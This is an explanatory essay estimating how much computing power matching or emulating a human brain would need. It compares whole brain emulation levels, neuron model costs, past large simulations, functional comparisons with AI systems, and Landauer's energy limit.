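A whole brain emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal workings as well as its outputs, so it may need more detail than a model that only has to match a person's performance. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put the difference between emulation and simulation in mathematical form. At each moment the brain has a state x. A rule f turns that state and the incoming input I into the next state, and a rule g turns the state into an output O:

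x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

Another system, with state X and rules F and G, simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance, when both start from matching states. It emulates the brain if F also matches the brain's rule f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

Taken literally, this rules out any copy that keeps matching the brain over time. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference between a brain and its copy can grow until the two behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest accepting a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise.

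How much computing power an emulation needs depends on how much detail it contains. An emulation of an old computer can reproduce the logic operations and ignore the currents in the circuits, because the two are far enough apart in scale that the logic doesn't depend on the details of the currents. A simulation of a turbulent fluid can't ignore the small eddies in the same way, because they keep influencing the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain is like the computer in this respect, and that at some level a simple description can replace everything below it. For example, a short formula for a synapse's effect on signals might replace a simulation of its chemistry. They conclude that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists. Nobody has established which level it is, so they estimate the computing power needed for each candidate separately.

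### The cost of one neuron

One of the simplest models that produce spikes is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which treats the membrane as a capacitor with a leak. An input current I charges it, and the charge drains away through a resistance R, so the voltage u changes according to

C × du/dt = I − (u − u_rest)/R

where C is the capacitance and u_rest is the resting voltage. When u reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets u. Izhikevich put this neuron at 5 FLOP per simulated millisecond in a 2004 comparison that Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, which is also the source of the counts given earlier for his own model and for Hodgkin–Huxley. Hodgkin–Huxley costs far more because it gives sodium, potassium and leak currents a conductance each, and controls them with gates that open and close at rates depending on the voltage.

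More computing does not necessarily produce more realistic firing. Izhikevich also checked how many features of real neurons each model could reproduce, and counted 3 for integrate-and-fire, 19 for Hodgkin–Huxley and 21 for his own. Hodgkin–Huxley needs more computing than Izhikevich's model, but its variables correspond to physical properties of the membrane. However, Izhikevich's model needs so little computing only because it uses coarse time steps. Zanichelli and colleagues cite later work by Skocik and Long, in which the model's behaviour changed with the length of the step and accurate runs could take hundreds or thousands of FLOP per millisecond. At that rate, the model loses most of its computing advantage over Hodgkin–Huxley.

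These models treat the neuron as a single point. A multi-compartment model divides its branches into short compartments, each with its own voltage, and lets current flow between neighbours. If every compartment is a Hodgkin–Huxley unit, the computing power needed rises in proportion to the number of compartments. Two to five may be enough to capture how the dendrites and the cell body interact. To capture the cell's full shape, modellers commonly make each compartment a tenth to a twentieth as long as the distance over which a voltage fades along the branch. Where branching is dense, compartments have to be 10 micrometres long or less. Sandberg and Bostrom allow about one compartment per synapse, or 10,000 per neuron.

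| Neuron model | FLOP per simulated millisecond | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons, without synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 | 5 × 10^14 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | 1,200 | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 5 compartments | 6,000 | 6 × 10^17 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 10,000 compartments | 1.2 × 10^7 | 1.2 × 10^21 |

Molecular dynamics goes further and tracks individual atoms, which helps researchers understand how an ion channel opens. Typical runs simulate picoseconds to nanoseconds, and even powerful machines manage only a few microseconds, but many important channel processes take milliseconds to seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues think it is currently unrealistic to emulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time, and expect molecular dynamics to supply measurements for coarser models instead.

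### The roadmap's levels

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail for simulating a brain and give computing figures for eight. To get each figure, they multiply the number of things a program has to update by the FLOP per update and the number of updates per second. They assume 1 FLOP per update for the population model, 10 for the spiking network and 1,000 for everything more detailed.

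| Level | What the model tracks | Things to update | Updates per second | FLOP/s as printed | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Population model | average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4. Spiking network | individual neurons and synapses | 10^15 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | voltages and currents in each compartment | 10^15 | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
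| 6. Metabolome | also concentrations of small molecules | 10^18 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| 7. Proteome | also protein levels and gene expression | 10^19 | 10^4 | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| 8. Protein complexes | also the states of the complexes | 10^20 | 10^4 | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | also where in the cell they are | 10^21 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| 10. Single molecules | the position of every molecule | 10^25 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

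Later writers quote different parts of this range. Zanichelli and colleagues give it as 10^15 to 10^30, which leaves out the figure for simulating single molecules. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a page by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, lists only 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25. These are the figures for levels 4 to 6, which most of the workshop's participants thought an emulation would need.

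Two of the printed figures do not equal the product of the factors beside them. For the spiking network, 10^15 connections × 10 FLOP × 1,000 updates per second is 10^19, ten times the printed value. For electrophysiology, the roadmap multiplies 1,000 FLOP per compartment per millisecond by 10,000 steps per second. It should multiply by 1,000, the number of milliseconds in a second, which gives a total of 10^21.

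An appendix to the roadmap also estimates the computing power needed for this kind of electrical model. For 10^11 neurons with 10^4 Hodgkin–Huxley compartments each, it gives 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. This figure is too low by a factor of 1,000 because it counts the operations needed to simulate a millisecond instead of a second. The corrected figure is 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which agrees with the corrected table.

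The memory figure in the same row is further off. At 14 bytes per compartment, 10^15 compartments need 1.12 × 10^17 bits, or 14,000 terabytes. The appendix gives 1.12 × 10^28 bits, which is too high by a factor of 10^11. That factor equals the number of neurons, which suggests that the number of neurons was multiplied in twice. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the appendix's figure as the top of the roadmap's storage range.

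Sandberg and Bostrom call their numbers debatable, but they were not very worried about errors of this size. They expected computing per dollar to rise tenfold roughly every four to six years, so needing ten times as much computing would delay an emulation by only about five years. Under the more optimistic of their two price trends, $1 million would have bought 10^18 FLOP/s by 2019, but at the 2020 price of a V100, it bought about 10^16.

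The lower rows also depend on a questionable assumption about how often the simulation must update. The proteome model updates every protein concentration 10,000 times per second, although the roadmap notes that gene expression changes over minutes to hours and could use longer steps. Updating the proteins once per second would cut their share of the computing from about 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP/s. Much of the increase from one level to the next therefore comes from updating slow chemical processes as often as fast ones. A program that updated each process at its own rate might avoid that part of the increase, unless the fast and slow processes interact too closely to separate.

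### Two scenarios from 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues work out the computing power needed at only two levels of detail, using models that resemble those researchers build. The simple model has leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose effect rises and fades along a fixed curve. The other, which they call moderately complex, has Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments each. Its synapses follow the Tsodyks–Markram model, in which each synapse has a stock of resources that spikes use up. The stock recovers over time, so a synapse weakens when spikes arrive in quick succession.

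The method is to count the operations in the equations, as Skocik and Long did, and multiply by the numbers of neurons and synapses in each species. The main calculation assumes 16-bit arithmetic and updates every neuron and synapse at every time step, typically 0.1 milliseconds. The project's web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), gives the totals for mouse and human. *Building Brains on a Computer*, by the project's leader, Schons, presents the same totals as those for the simplest kind of neuron and converts them into numbers of graphics chips (GPUs).

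| Brain | Neurons | Memory | FLOP/s, simplest neurons | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | fits on one GPU | about 10^12 (scaled from the mouse) | 1 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1–2 terabytes | 5–10 × 10^15 | about 20 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1,000–3,000 terabytes | about 10^19 | about 20,000 |

The mouse estimate passes a rough check. At 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre, a mouse brain of about 440 cubic millimetres has about 2 × 10^11 synapses. The estimate therefore implies 2 to 5 operations per synapse per time step, which is reasonable for a simple synapse. Applying the same range to the fly's 50 million synapses gives the figure in the table, which is well under 1 per cent of what one modern GPU can do.

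In the moderately complex scenario, a single GPU is still enough to simulate a fly brain, and a small cluster is enough for a mouse brain. A human brain would need a cluster about as capable as Colossus, which xAI built from 100,000 H100 chips and which could in theory exceed 10^20 FLOP/s.

Even the simplest human model needs a hundred times the top of the range that Carlsmith found plausible in his work for Coefficient Giving, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Its neurons are no more elaborate than his, but it needs more computing power because it updates every synapse 10,000 times per second, when a spike reaches each synapse at most once per second. Zanichelli and colleagues also calculated an event-driven version, in which synapses need no computation between spikes, and found that it lowers the requirement by a few orders of magnitude. In the moderately complex scenario, the simulation still has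 to update the Hodgkin–Huxley neurons at every time step because their currents change continuously. Using Izhikevich's operation count, the neurons alone take 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, with five compartments in each of 86 billion neurons.

Being event-driven helps less if each arriving spike forces the program to recalculate the whole neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom quote a formula for the cost of one second in a program that updates neurons at every step and synapses only when they receive a spike:

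c_U × N/dt + c_P × F × N × p

Here N is the number of neurons, dt the time step, F the firing rate and p the number of synapses per neuron, while c_U is the computation needed to update a neuron and c_P the computation needed to deliver a spike. With 10^11 neurons and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the program makes 10^15 neuron updates per second. If each neuron fires once per second and has 10^4 synapses, the program also makes 10^15 spike deliveries per second. A fully event-driven program that updated a neuron for every arriving spike would make as many updates and would also have to manage a queue of events. The large reduction in computation comes from not updating synapses between spikes, and it shrinks if the network fires more often.

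Neither scenario gives an upper bound on the computing power needed, because both leave out neuromodulators, glia and long-term changes in synaptic strength. An emulation with these omissions could not form new memories. Sandberg and Bostrom compare a brain model without synaptic change to a severely confused person with amnesia. The estimates also exclude the computing needed to fit the model to data beforehand, which Zanichelli and colleagues found too variable to estimate.

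### What machines have run

More than twenty years ago, Izhikevich ran a network with as many neurons and synapses as a human brain. The table compares that run with two that Sandberg and Bostrom describe from the next two years, and with a human-scale model that researchers at Fudan University in China ran in 2024.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Slower than real time by | Main simplification |
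|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 10^11 | 10^15 | 27 processors | over 4 million times | wiring generated afresh whenever needed |
| Cortical columns, 2006 | 22 million, 6 compartments each | 11 billion | Blue Gene | 5,942 times | no wiring from scans |
| Mouse-sized network, 2007 | 8 million, Izhikevich model | 50 billion | Blue Gene, 4,096 processors | 10 times | single-point neurons, low firing rate |
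| Fudan model, 2024 | 86 billion | about 5 × 10^13 | 14,000 GPUs | 120 times | wiring extrapolated from an MRI scan |

The slowdown alone is not very informative, because researchers choose the size of a model to suit their machine and how long they are willing to wait. Multiplying the slowdown by the machine's speed gives a more useful figure. Izhikevich's 27 processors each ran at 3 billion clock ticks per second and took 50 days to simulate one second, which comes to 3.5 × 10^17 ticks. If each tick did roughly one operation, a real-time run would have needed somewhat more than Carlsmith's upper figure, with some of those operations spent on regenerating the wiring.

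The cortical columns needed far more computation for their size. Blue Gene could perform 11.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s and ran for 5,942 seconds, so 7 × 10^16 FLOP were available for one simulated second of 22 million neurons. By Izhikevich's count, the equations for the neurons' 132 million compartments take only 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP. Most of the computation went to the synapses, each of which had three variables, and some of the machine's capacity went unused. If we scale up by the number of synapses, the same program would need 6 × 10^20 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP/s for a human brain. These two real programs therefore imply requirements that differ by three to four orders of magnitude or more, mostly because of how much detail each included and how efficiently it ran.

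The running time also depends on how often the neurons fire. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes a platform for simulating the whole human brain, cites an earlier model of cat cortex with 1.6 billion neurons that ran on 147,456 processors. At an average of one spike per neuron per second, that model would run 643 times slower than real time. The slowdown grows in proportion to the firing rate, so at five spikes per second it would run more than 3,000 times slower.

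The Fudan model simulated about five minutes of biological time, which took around ten hours at that speed. To fit the model on their machine, the researchers gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, which Schons estimates is a fifth to a tenth of the real number. They estimated the connections from a scan of one author's brain. The scan's resolution was far too coarse to show single cells.

A recent run on Fugaku used a smaller but more detailed model. It covered the whole mouse cortex with 9 million biophysical neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the paper's title as cited in *CerebroSim* (2026). The model had about 10,000 times fewer neurons than the Fudan model but nearly five times as many synapses on each. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) describes the purpose of such a model as running virtual experiments on the cortex.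 *CerebroSim* itself presents a simulator for 100 trillion synapses, the bottom of the human range, on the LineShine supercomputer.

### Why the processors wait

Schons attributes the Fudan model's slowness mainly to communication. In a brain, each neuron sends spikes along its own axon. In a cluster, spikes between neurons on different chips have to share cables, and the receiving chip can't continue its calculations until all the incoming spikes have arrived. The cables carry only so much data per second, so the GPUs spent much of their time waiting for data from each other. Programmers reduce the traffic by sending only the time and origin of each spike, and by bundling all the spikes for the same destination into one message. This accounted for part of the 2007 run's speed.

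Memory causes a similar delay inside each chip. The simplest human model needs at least 1,000 terabytes, or 50 gigabytes on each of 20,000 GPUs. If a program reads all of that at every step of 0.1 milliseconds, each chip has to fetch 500 terabytes per second, but Nvidia rates the H100 at a little over 3. The model would run about 150 times slower than real time even if the arithmetic took no time. The chip does only a few operations on each synapse's data before it has to fetch more, whereas in matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a language model, it can reuse a number many times after fetching it.

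The imbalance has grown because chipmakers have improved arithmetic faster than memory or the links between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak FLOP/s has risen about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold, and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. At these rates, arithmetic speed grows about 59,000-fold over twenty years, memory bandwidth 110-fold and link bandwidth 29-fold. Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, performs some 42,000 times as many operations per second as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004, but has only 540 times as much memory. Its 5,400 terabytes are slightly less than the roadmap's spiking network needs.

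Event-driven programs reduce memory access as well as arithmetic because they don't read idle synapses. Many neuromorphic chips work this way, but most software for ordinary GPUs still lacks the functions needed to do so.

### Size and function

The Fudan model has the right number of neurons, but simulating that many cannot show that they behave like a person's neurons. Its wiring is an extrapolation, and most of the synapses are missing. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as an emulation only if it includes nearly all the neurons, follows a wiring diagram accurate to the level of synapses, distinguishes types of cell, and works on the timescale of spikes. No one has such a diagram for a human brain. The largest piece of human cortex reconstructed in that detail is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain.

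A much smaller model has better evidence behind it. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley built a model of the fruit fly's brain from its wiring diagram, with over 127,000 neurons. When they fed simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model also predicted circuits for grooming. Most of the simulated brain was silent during these tests, and the model does not fly, learn or court. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, by Schons, points out that a modern laptop can run a brain of this size. Simulating the worm *C. elegans* takes even less computing power. Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple neurons, more than six times as many as the worm has.

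Modellers lack the data to set the parameters. Different combinations of parameter values can produce the same recorded activity, so a model that fits the recordings may still have the wrong values. The best recordings of the worm cover about half its neurons for a few minutes. Researchers have a more demanding test for models of larval zebrafish, called ZAPBench. A model receives ten seconds of recorded activity and is scored on its predictions for each of more than 70,000 neurons over the next thirty seconds. Anthony Zador and colleagues have proposed testing behaviour instead, by checking whether a virtual animal acts like the real one in an unfamiliar environment. A model could pass one of these tests and fail the other, and nobody can yet apply either to a whole human brain.

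## What do working machines, energy limits and communication rates imply?

Engineers have not built a working copy of a human brain, but they have built machines that do some of its jobs, and the operations those machines use are easy to count. The functional method divides that count by the share of the brain that does the same job:

FLOP/s for the whole brain ≈ FLOP/s of the machine ÷ share of the brain it replaces

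This method doesn't require a theory of how neurons compute. However, it works only if the machine does the whole job of the region it replaces and that region is typical of the rest of the brain.

### Moravec's retina

The retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, was Moravec's choice because neuroscientists understand it unusually well and because robots need similar operations. Its output comes from about a million ganglion cells, each of which reports on one small patch of the image through its own fibre in the optic nerve. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, treats each report as the detection of an edge or a movement. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for one such detection, and he took the retina to process about ten images per second:

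10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second

Moravec put the brain's volume at 100,000 times the retina's, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain, or only 1,000 per neuron. He thought this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His estimate was for efficient programs that do the combined work of groups of about a thousand neurons.

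Moravec's estimate rose over the years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10^12 per second. In the 1980s he started from the retina, scaled up by the number of neurons, and got 10^13. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. The last increase came entirely from the change in scaling rule, since his figure for the retina stayed at 10^9.

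That figure leaves out some of what the retina does. The retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adjusts to different light levels and helps suppress vision while the eyes jump. Ten images per second may also be too few, since people can notice flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second, but correcting for this would multiply the estimate by five at most.

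Carlsmith compares Moravec's estimate with two neural networks that predict the spikes of ganglion cells. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained one in 2019 on recordings from salamanders watching natural scenes. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, when the cells' reliability was 0.8. The network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, nearly all of it in the early layers, which every cell shares, so the computing per cell depends on how many cells the network serves. A typical experiment records 5 to 15 cells, which gives about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s for each. If the same network served 2,500 cells, as one of the researchers thought possible, each would need only about 10^7 FLOP/s. Carlsmith uses the lower figure and gets 10^13 FLOP/s for a retina with a million ganglion cells. The higher figure would give 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

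The other network, by Batty and colleagues, used recordings from primates and captured about 80 per cent of the explainable variation. Carlsmith estimates that it needs 10^8 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina, but is unsure how to extend either model to a whole retina.

Both networks need at least 10,000 times as much computing as Moravec allowed. This may be partly because predicting every spike is a different task from detecting edges and motion. The networks may also be wasteful. An image classifier described below takes in about 150,000 numbers per image and can sort ten images per second into a thousand categories with 10^10 FLOP/s. The salamander network uses twice as much computing to predict cells' responses to black-and-white images of 50 by 50 pixels. It would be odd if the retina's share of visual processing took more computing than a program that both detects edges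 and recognises the object.

### From the retina to the brain

The answer for the whole brain also depends on what one scales by. Carlsmith compares several possibilities:

| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 10^9 | From the salamander network's 10^13 | From the primate network's 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
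| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |

Even the ratio of the brain's mass to the retina's is uncertain, because Moravec put the retina's weight at 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar at 0.4 grams. Sandberg objected to scaling by volume because the retina's tissue has a different structure from the brain's and works under different constraints. He preferred to scale by the number of neurons. Moravec replied that evolution can shrink neurons where space is short, so counting them could mislead just as easily.

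The retina differs from the rest of the brain in ways that matter more than its size. It learns less, its cells have fewer connections, and signals mostly pass through it in one direction, whereas the cortex has many loops. It also has to be thin and transparent enough for light to reach the receptors. If learning and feedback need a lot of computing, scaling up from the retina gives too low an answer. Moravec argued that the answer could instead be too high, because vision is so important to survival that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average nerve tissue. Several retina specialists told Carlsmith that they were fairly sympathetic to scaling up, and one of them, Markus Meister, did not see the retina as especially simple compared with other circuits.

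Carlsmith treats the results from the two networks, 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, as weak evidence that the brain might need more than the 10^13 to 10^17 he got from the mechanistic method. The main weakness of scaling up from the retina is that it is so small compared with the brain. An error in the computing per cell or in the scaling factor carries over in full to the total.

### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

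The visual cortex is closer to the rest of the brain in structure, and artificial networks do at least one of its jobs well. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, its five best guesses include the right label 95 per cent of the time, about the same rate as one human who took the test. People can recognise roughly ten images per second, and at that speed the classifier needs 10^10 FLOP/s.

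Recordings give the comparison some support. Early layers of such networks contain units that respond to edges at particular angles, as neurons do in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Cadena and colleagues used a network trained on image classification to predict spikes in monkey V1, and it accounted for 51.6 per cent of the variation that a model could explain. But the image accounted for more than 15 per cent of the variation in the responses of only about half of the 307 neurons they recorded. In other experiments, V1 in mice also responded to the animal's movements and to where it thought it was in a maze.

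The classifier does only part of the region's job. The visual cortex also builds a picture of a three-dimensional space, predicts what will happen next and keeps learning, while the weights of an ordinary classifier stay fixed. Several experts rejected the idea that each area of the cortex has one special task.

The classifier may not fully match people even at classifying images. The standard ImageNet test has 1,000 categories, while people can probably recognise more than 10,000, including particular objects such as their own mug. When researchers tested image recognition systems on ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to remove misleading regularities, performance fell by 40 to 45 percentage points. A later, larger network made up much of the loss but needed about 100 times as much computing as EfficientNet-B2.

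Carlsmith accounts for these problems by guessing how much of the visual cortex's capacity goes to tasks like image classification, and how many times more computing a classifier would need to match people fully. V1 has perhaps 0.3 to 3 per cent of the brain's neurons, and the whole visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10 per cent.

| Share of capacity used for classification | Share of whole brain | Computing relative to the classifier | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
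|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of visual cortex | 0.1–1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| 1% of visual cortex | 0.01–0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| 1% of V1 | 0.003–0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The factor of 10 corrects for the retina's higher resolution, and the factor of 100 comes from the larger network. Carlsmith admits he pulled the factor of 1,000 "out of thin air". Starting from a different task would also change the total. EfficientDet-D7, which locates several objects in an image as well as naming them, uses 300 times as many FLOP per image as the classifier.

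He worries most that the first guess, the fraction of the visual cortex a classifier replaces, may be meaningless, like asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. If the two things have no common measure, even a cautious answer such as "at least a millionth" doesn't help. He takes some weak reassurance from the table, where getting far above 10^17 FLOP/s requires assuming that the classifier has less than about a thousandth of the computing needed to do the work of 1 per cent of V1.

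### Drexler's comparisons

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler applied the method to other tasks. Carlsmith lists two of his examples beside one from Kurzweil:

| Task and system | FLOP/s | Assumed share of the brain | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, Baidu's Deep Speech 2 | 10^9 | more than 0.1% | 10^12 |
| Translation, Google's 2016 system, one sentence per second | 10^11 | 1% | 10^13 |
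| Locating sounds, program by Lloyd Watts (Kurzweil) | 10^11 calculations per second | 0.1% | 10^14 |

Drexler concluded that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s would exceed the brain's "basic functional capacity", as AI Impacts quotes him. He based the share of the brain used by a task on the neural activity that could be contributing to it at the time, not on the size of a brain region. This avoids the problem that a cortical area does many jobs, but nobody has measured that activity for speech or translation. If the share for translation were 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the estimate for the whole brain would rise from 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

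Two systems can also produce the same output without doing the same work. Translating a sentence may lead a person to picture the scene, notice a joke and remember it a week later. If the brain does this extra work while it translates, the observed activity includes more than translation, and dividing by all of that activity gives too low an estimate of the computing power the brain needs.

The method also fails for tasks that brains do badly. Multiplying two long numbers in one's head occupies a good deal of the brain for a minute, but a computer does it in one operation. Scaling up from that would suggest that matching the whole brain takes almost no computing power. Seeing and hearing are fairer tests because evolution strongly favored doing them efficiently.

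### The running cost of a language model

Language models do a much wider range of mental work than the systems Drexler used. They produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Take a model with 49 billion active parameters, meaning the ones it uses for any given token (it may store many more). Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the computing comes to:

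2 × 49 × 10^9 ≈ 10^11 FLOP per token

10^11 FLOP × 50 tokens per second = 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s

This leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text. Judged by arithmetic speed alone, one V100 could produce twenty such streams at once, but the active parameters alone take up 98 gigabytes at two bytes each, which is more than its memory can hold.

A computing rate of 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s is enough for any task that this model does as well and as fast as a person, whatever share of the brain the task occupies. That is half the low end of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, and at that rate the model writes far faster than anyone talks. Matching a person who speaks 150 words per minute, or about three tokens per second, would take 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s.

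Carlsmith's number, however, has to be large enough for every cognitive task a brain can perform, and language models still fail at some tasks people can do. A model that handles only text can't judge a photograph or control a hand. Its parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so it doesn't learn a job over months as an employee does. Adding the missing abilities might take a thousand times more computing, or hardly any more if the model only needs better training. We can't tell which from the amount of computing the model uses to run.

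Speed in tokens can also be a poor guide to how much computing a good answer takes, because many models write out long reasoning before they reply. Ten thousand tokens of reasoning take about 10^15 FLOP and, at 50 tokens per second, 200 seconds. If a person answers the same question in 10 seconds, a computer needs 10^14 FLOP/s to keep up. If the model succeeds only when someone picks the best of 100 attempts, completing them all in 10 seconds takes 10^16 FLOP/s, well inside the range of the brain-based estimates. A fair comparison requires counting all the tokens behind an answer of human quality, including those from failed attempts, and dividing by the time a person would take.

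None of this includes the computing that went into training the model, which is a separate and much larger sum.

### The energy limit

Physics sets a numerical limit on part of what a 20-watt machine can do, whatever its design. Some physical limits are too high to be useful. Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5 × 10^50 operations per second, but the matter in it would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. The limit method uses a tighter bound, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961.

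A bit that may be 0 or 1 has two possible states. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, which leaves one. Since the second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, the entropy that the memory loses has to appear in its surroundings, normally as heat. The least energy this can take is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. The brain works at about 310 kelvin, so

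E = 1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit

20 watts ÷ (3 × 10^−21 joules) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second

Sandberg's 2016 figure, 1.6 × 10^22 per second, is only a little more than twice as high. It is higher because he used 1.3 × 10^−21 joules per erasure. The formula gives that value if you use the base-ten logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm, so the difference may be a slip.

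Only part of the brain's 20 watts can go to computing. Carlsmith collected loose estimates that 40 per cent of the brain's energy goes to upkeep, such as making proteins and fats. Some of the rest moves signals from place to place. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) cites Levy and Calvert (2021) for a much more uneven split, with about 95 per cent of neural energy going to communication and the rest to the equivalent of multiplying and adding. If only 5 per cent of the 20 watts, or 1 watt, were available for erasing bits, the limit would fall to about 3 × 10^20 erasures per second.

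Other estimates of the communication share are lower. One study that Carlsmith cites attributes 17 per cent of the energy used in grey matter to spikes, and AI Impacts guesses that at least 10 per cent of the brain's energy goes to communication. The share depends largely on what counts as communication, since a spike both carries a message and expresses the result of a calculation. Even the most extreme of these splits between communication and computation lowers the limit by little more than a factor of ten.

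Chips are far from the energy limit. The V100 uses about a billion times kT ln 2 for each FLOP. Sharma takes 10^12 FLOP per joule as realistic for AI hardware in 2026. At that efficiency, 20 watts would support 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. His table lists the brain at 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 operations per joule, but this is just the usual estimate of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s divided by 20 watts, so it isn't separate evidence of how much the brain computes.

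### From erased bits to FLOP

An ordinary FLOP takes in two numbers and produces one of the same length. Unless the computer keeps a copy of the inputs, it erases at least as many bits as one number contains. With 8-bit numbers, 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second would allow at most 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Real circuits also erase intermediate results. An efficient digital design for multiplying two 8-bit numbers erases 512 bits, which reduces the maximum to about 10^19 multiplications per second.

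These limits would apply to the brain if it performed ordinary FLOP. Carlsmith extends his bridge analogy to show why they might fail if it does not. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the builders of the old bridge used no more than 100,000 pounds. If they built in brick, 100,000 bricks are enough for another bridge. If they built in steel, you can infer very little from the mortar, because a steel beam might replace many bricks and need hardly any mortar. Similarly, some process in the brain might erase one bit and still take a thousand FLOP to reproduce.

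Some calculations don't require erasing any information. Two prime numbers and their product contain the same information, so finding the factors loses none, though it may take a computer an enormous number of FLOP. A computer can in fact do any calculation in steps that it can reverse to recover the input. For example, it can keep one of the inputs to each multiplication and later run the calculation in reverse to clear its memory without erasing anything. In theory this takes only moderately more time and memory, although some experts dispute the details. Landauer's principle by itself therefore doesn't limit how many FLOP/s matching the brain could require.

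Whether the energy limit works as a ceiling in practice depends on how the brain computes. The physicist Jess Riedel pointed out that perception must discard a lot of information. For example, trillions of photons entering the eye may lead to a decision to dodge a rock to the left. Jared Kaplan, also a physicist, expected computing systems to erase roughly one bit per operation, because they can do few complicated things with a single bit before discarding it. Christiano was less sure that erasing is the natural way to compute. If evolution had found useful reversible mechanisms, brains might have relied on them from the start.

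The brain's hardware is a better reason to doubt this. A reversible computer saves energy only if its parts waste almost none, and the brain's parts waste a lot. A spike in the cortex releases 10^10 to 10^11 kT, largely to pass on one bit. Even one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, releases about 25 kT, roughly 36 times the Landauer minimum. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP. Since 20 watts corresponds to about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second, this would limit the brain to the equivalent of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The argument depends on Christiano's judgement of what a molecule can do and hardly at all on Landauer's principle.

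Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, saw no sign that biology uses anything like his field's designs, but he thought that some nearly reversible processes might contribute to the brain's computing. Carlsmith agrees with the experts who expected the computing requirement to be below the number of erasures, probably by several orders of magnitude, but he does not consider the argument conclusive. Someone who accepts the argument could use the limit to exclude the highest values from a probability distribution.

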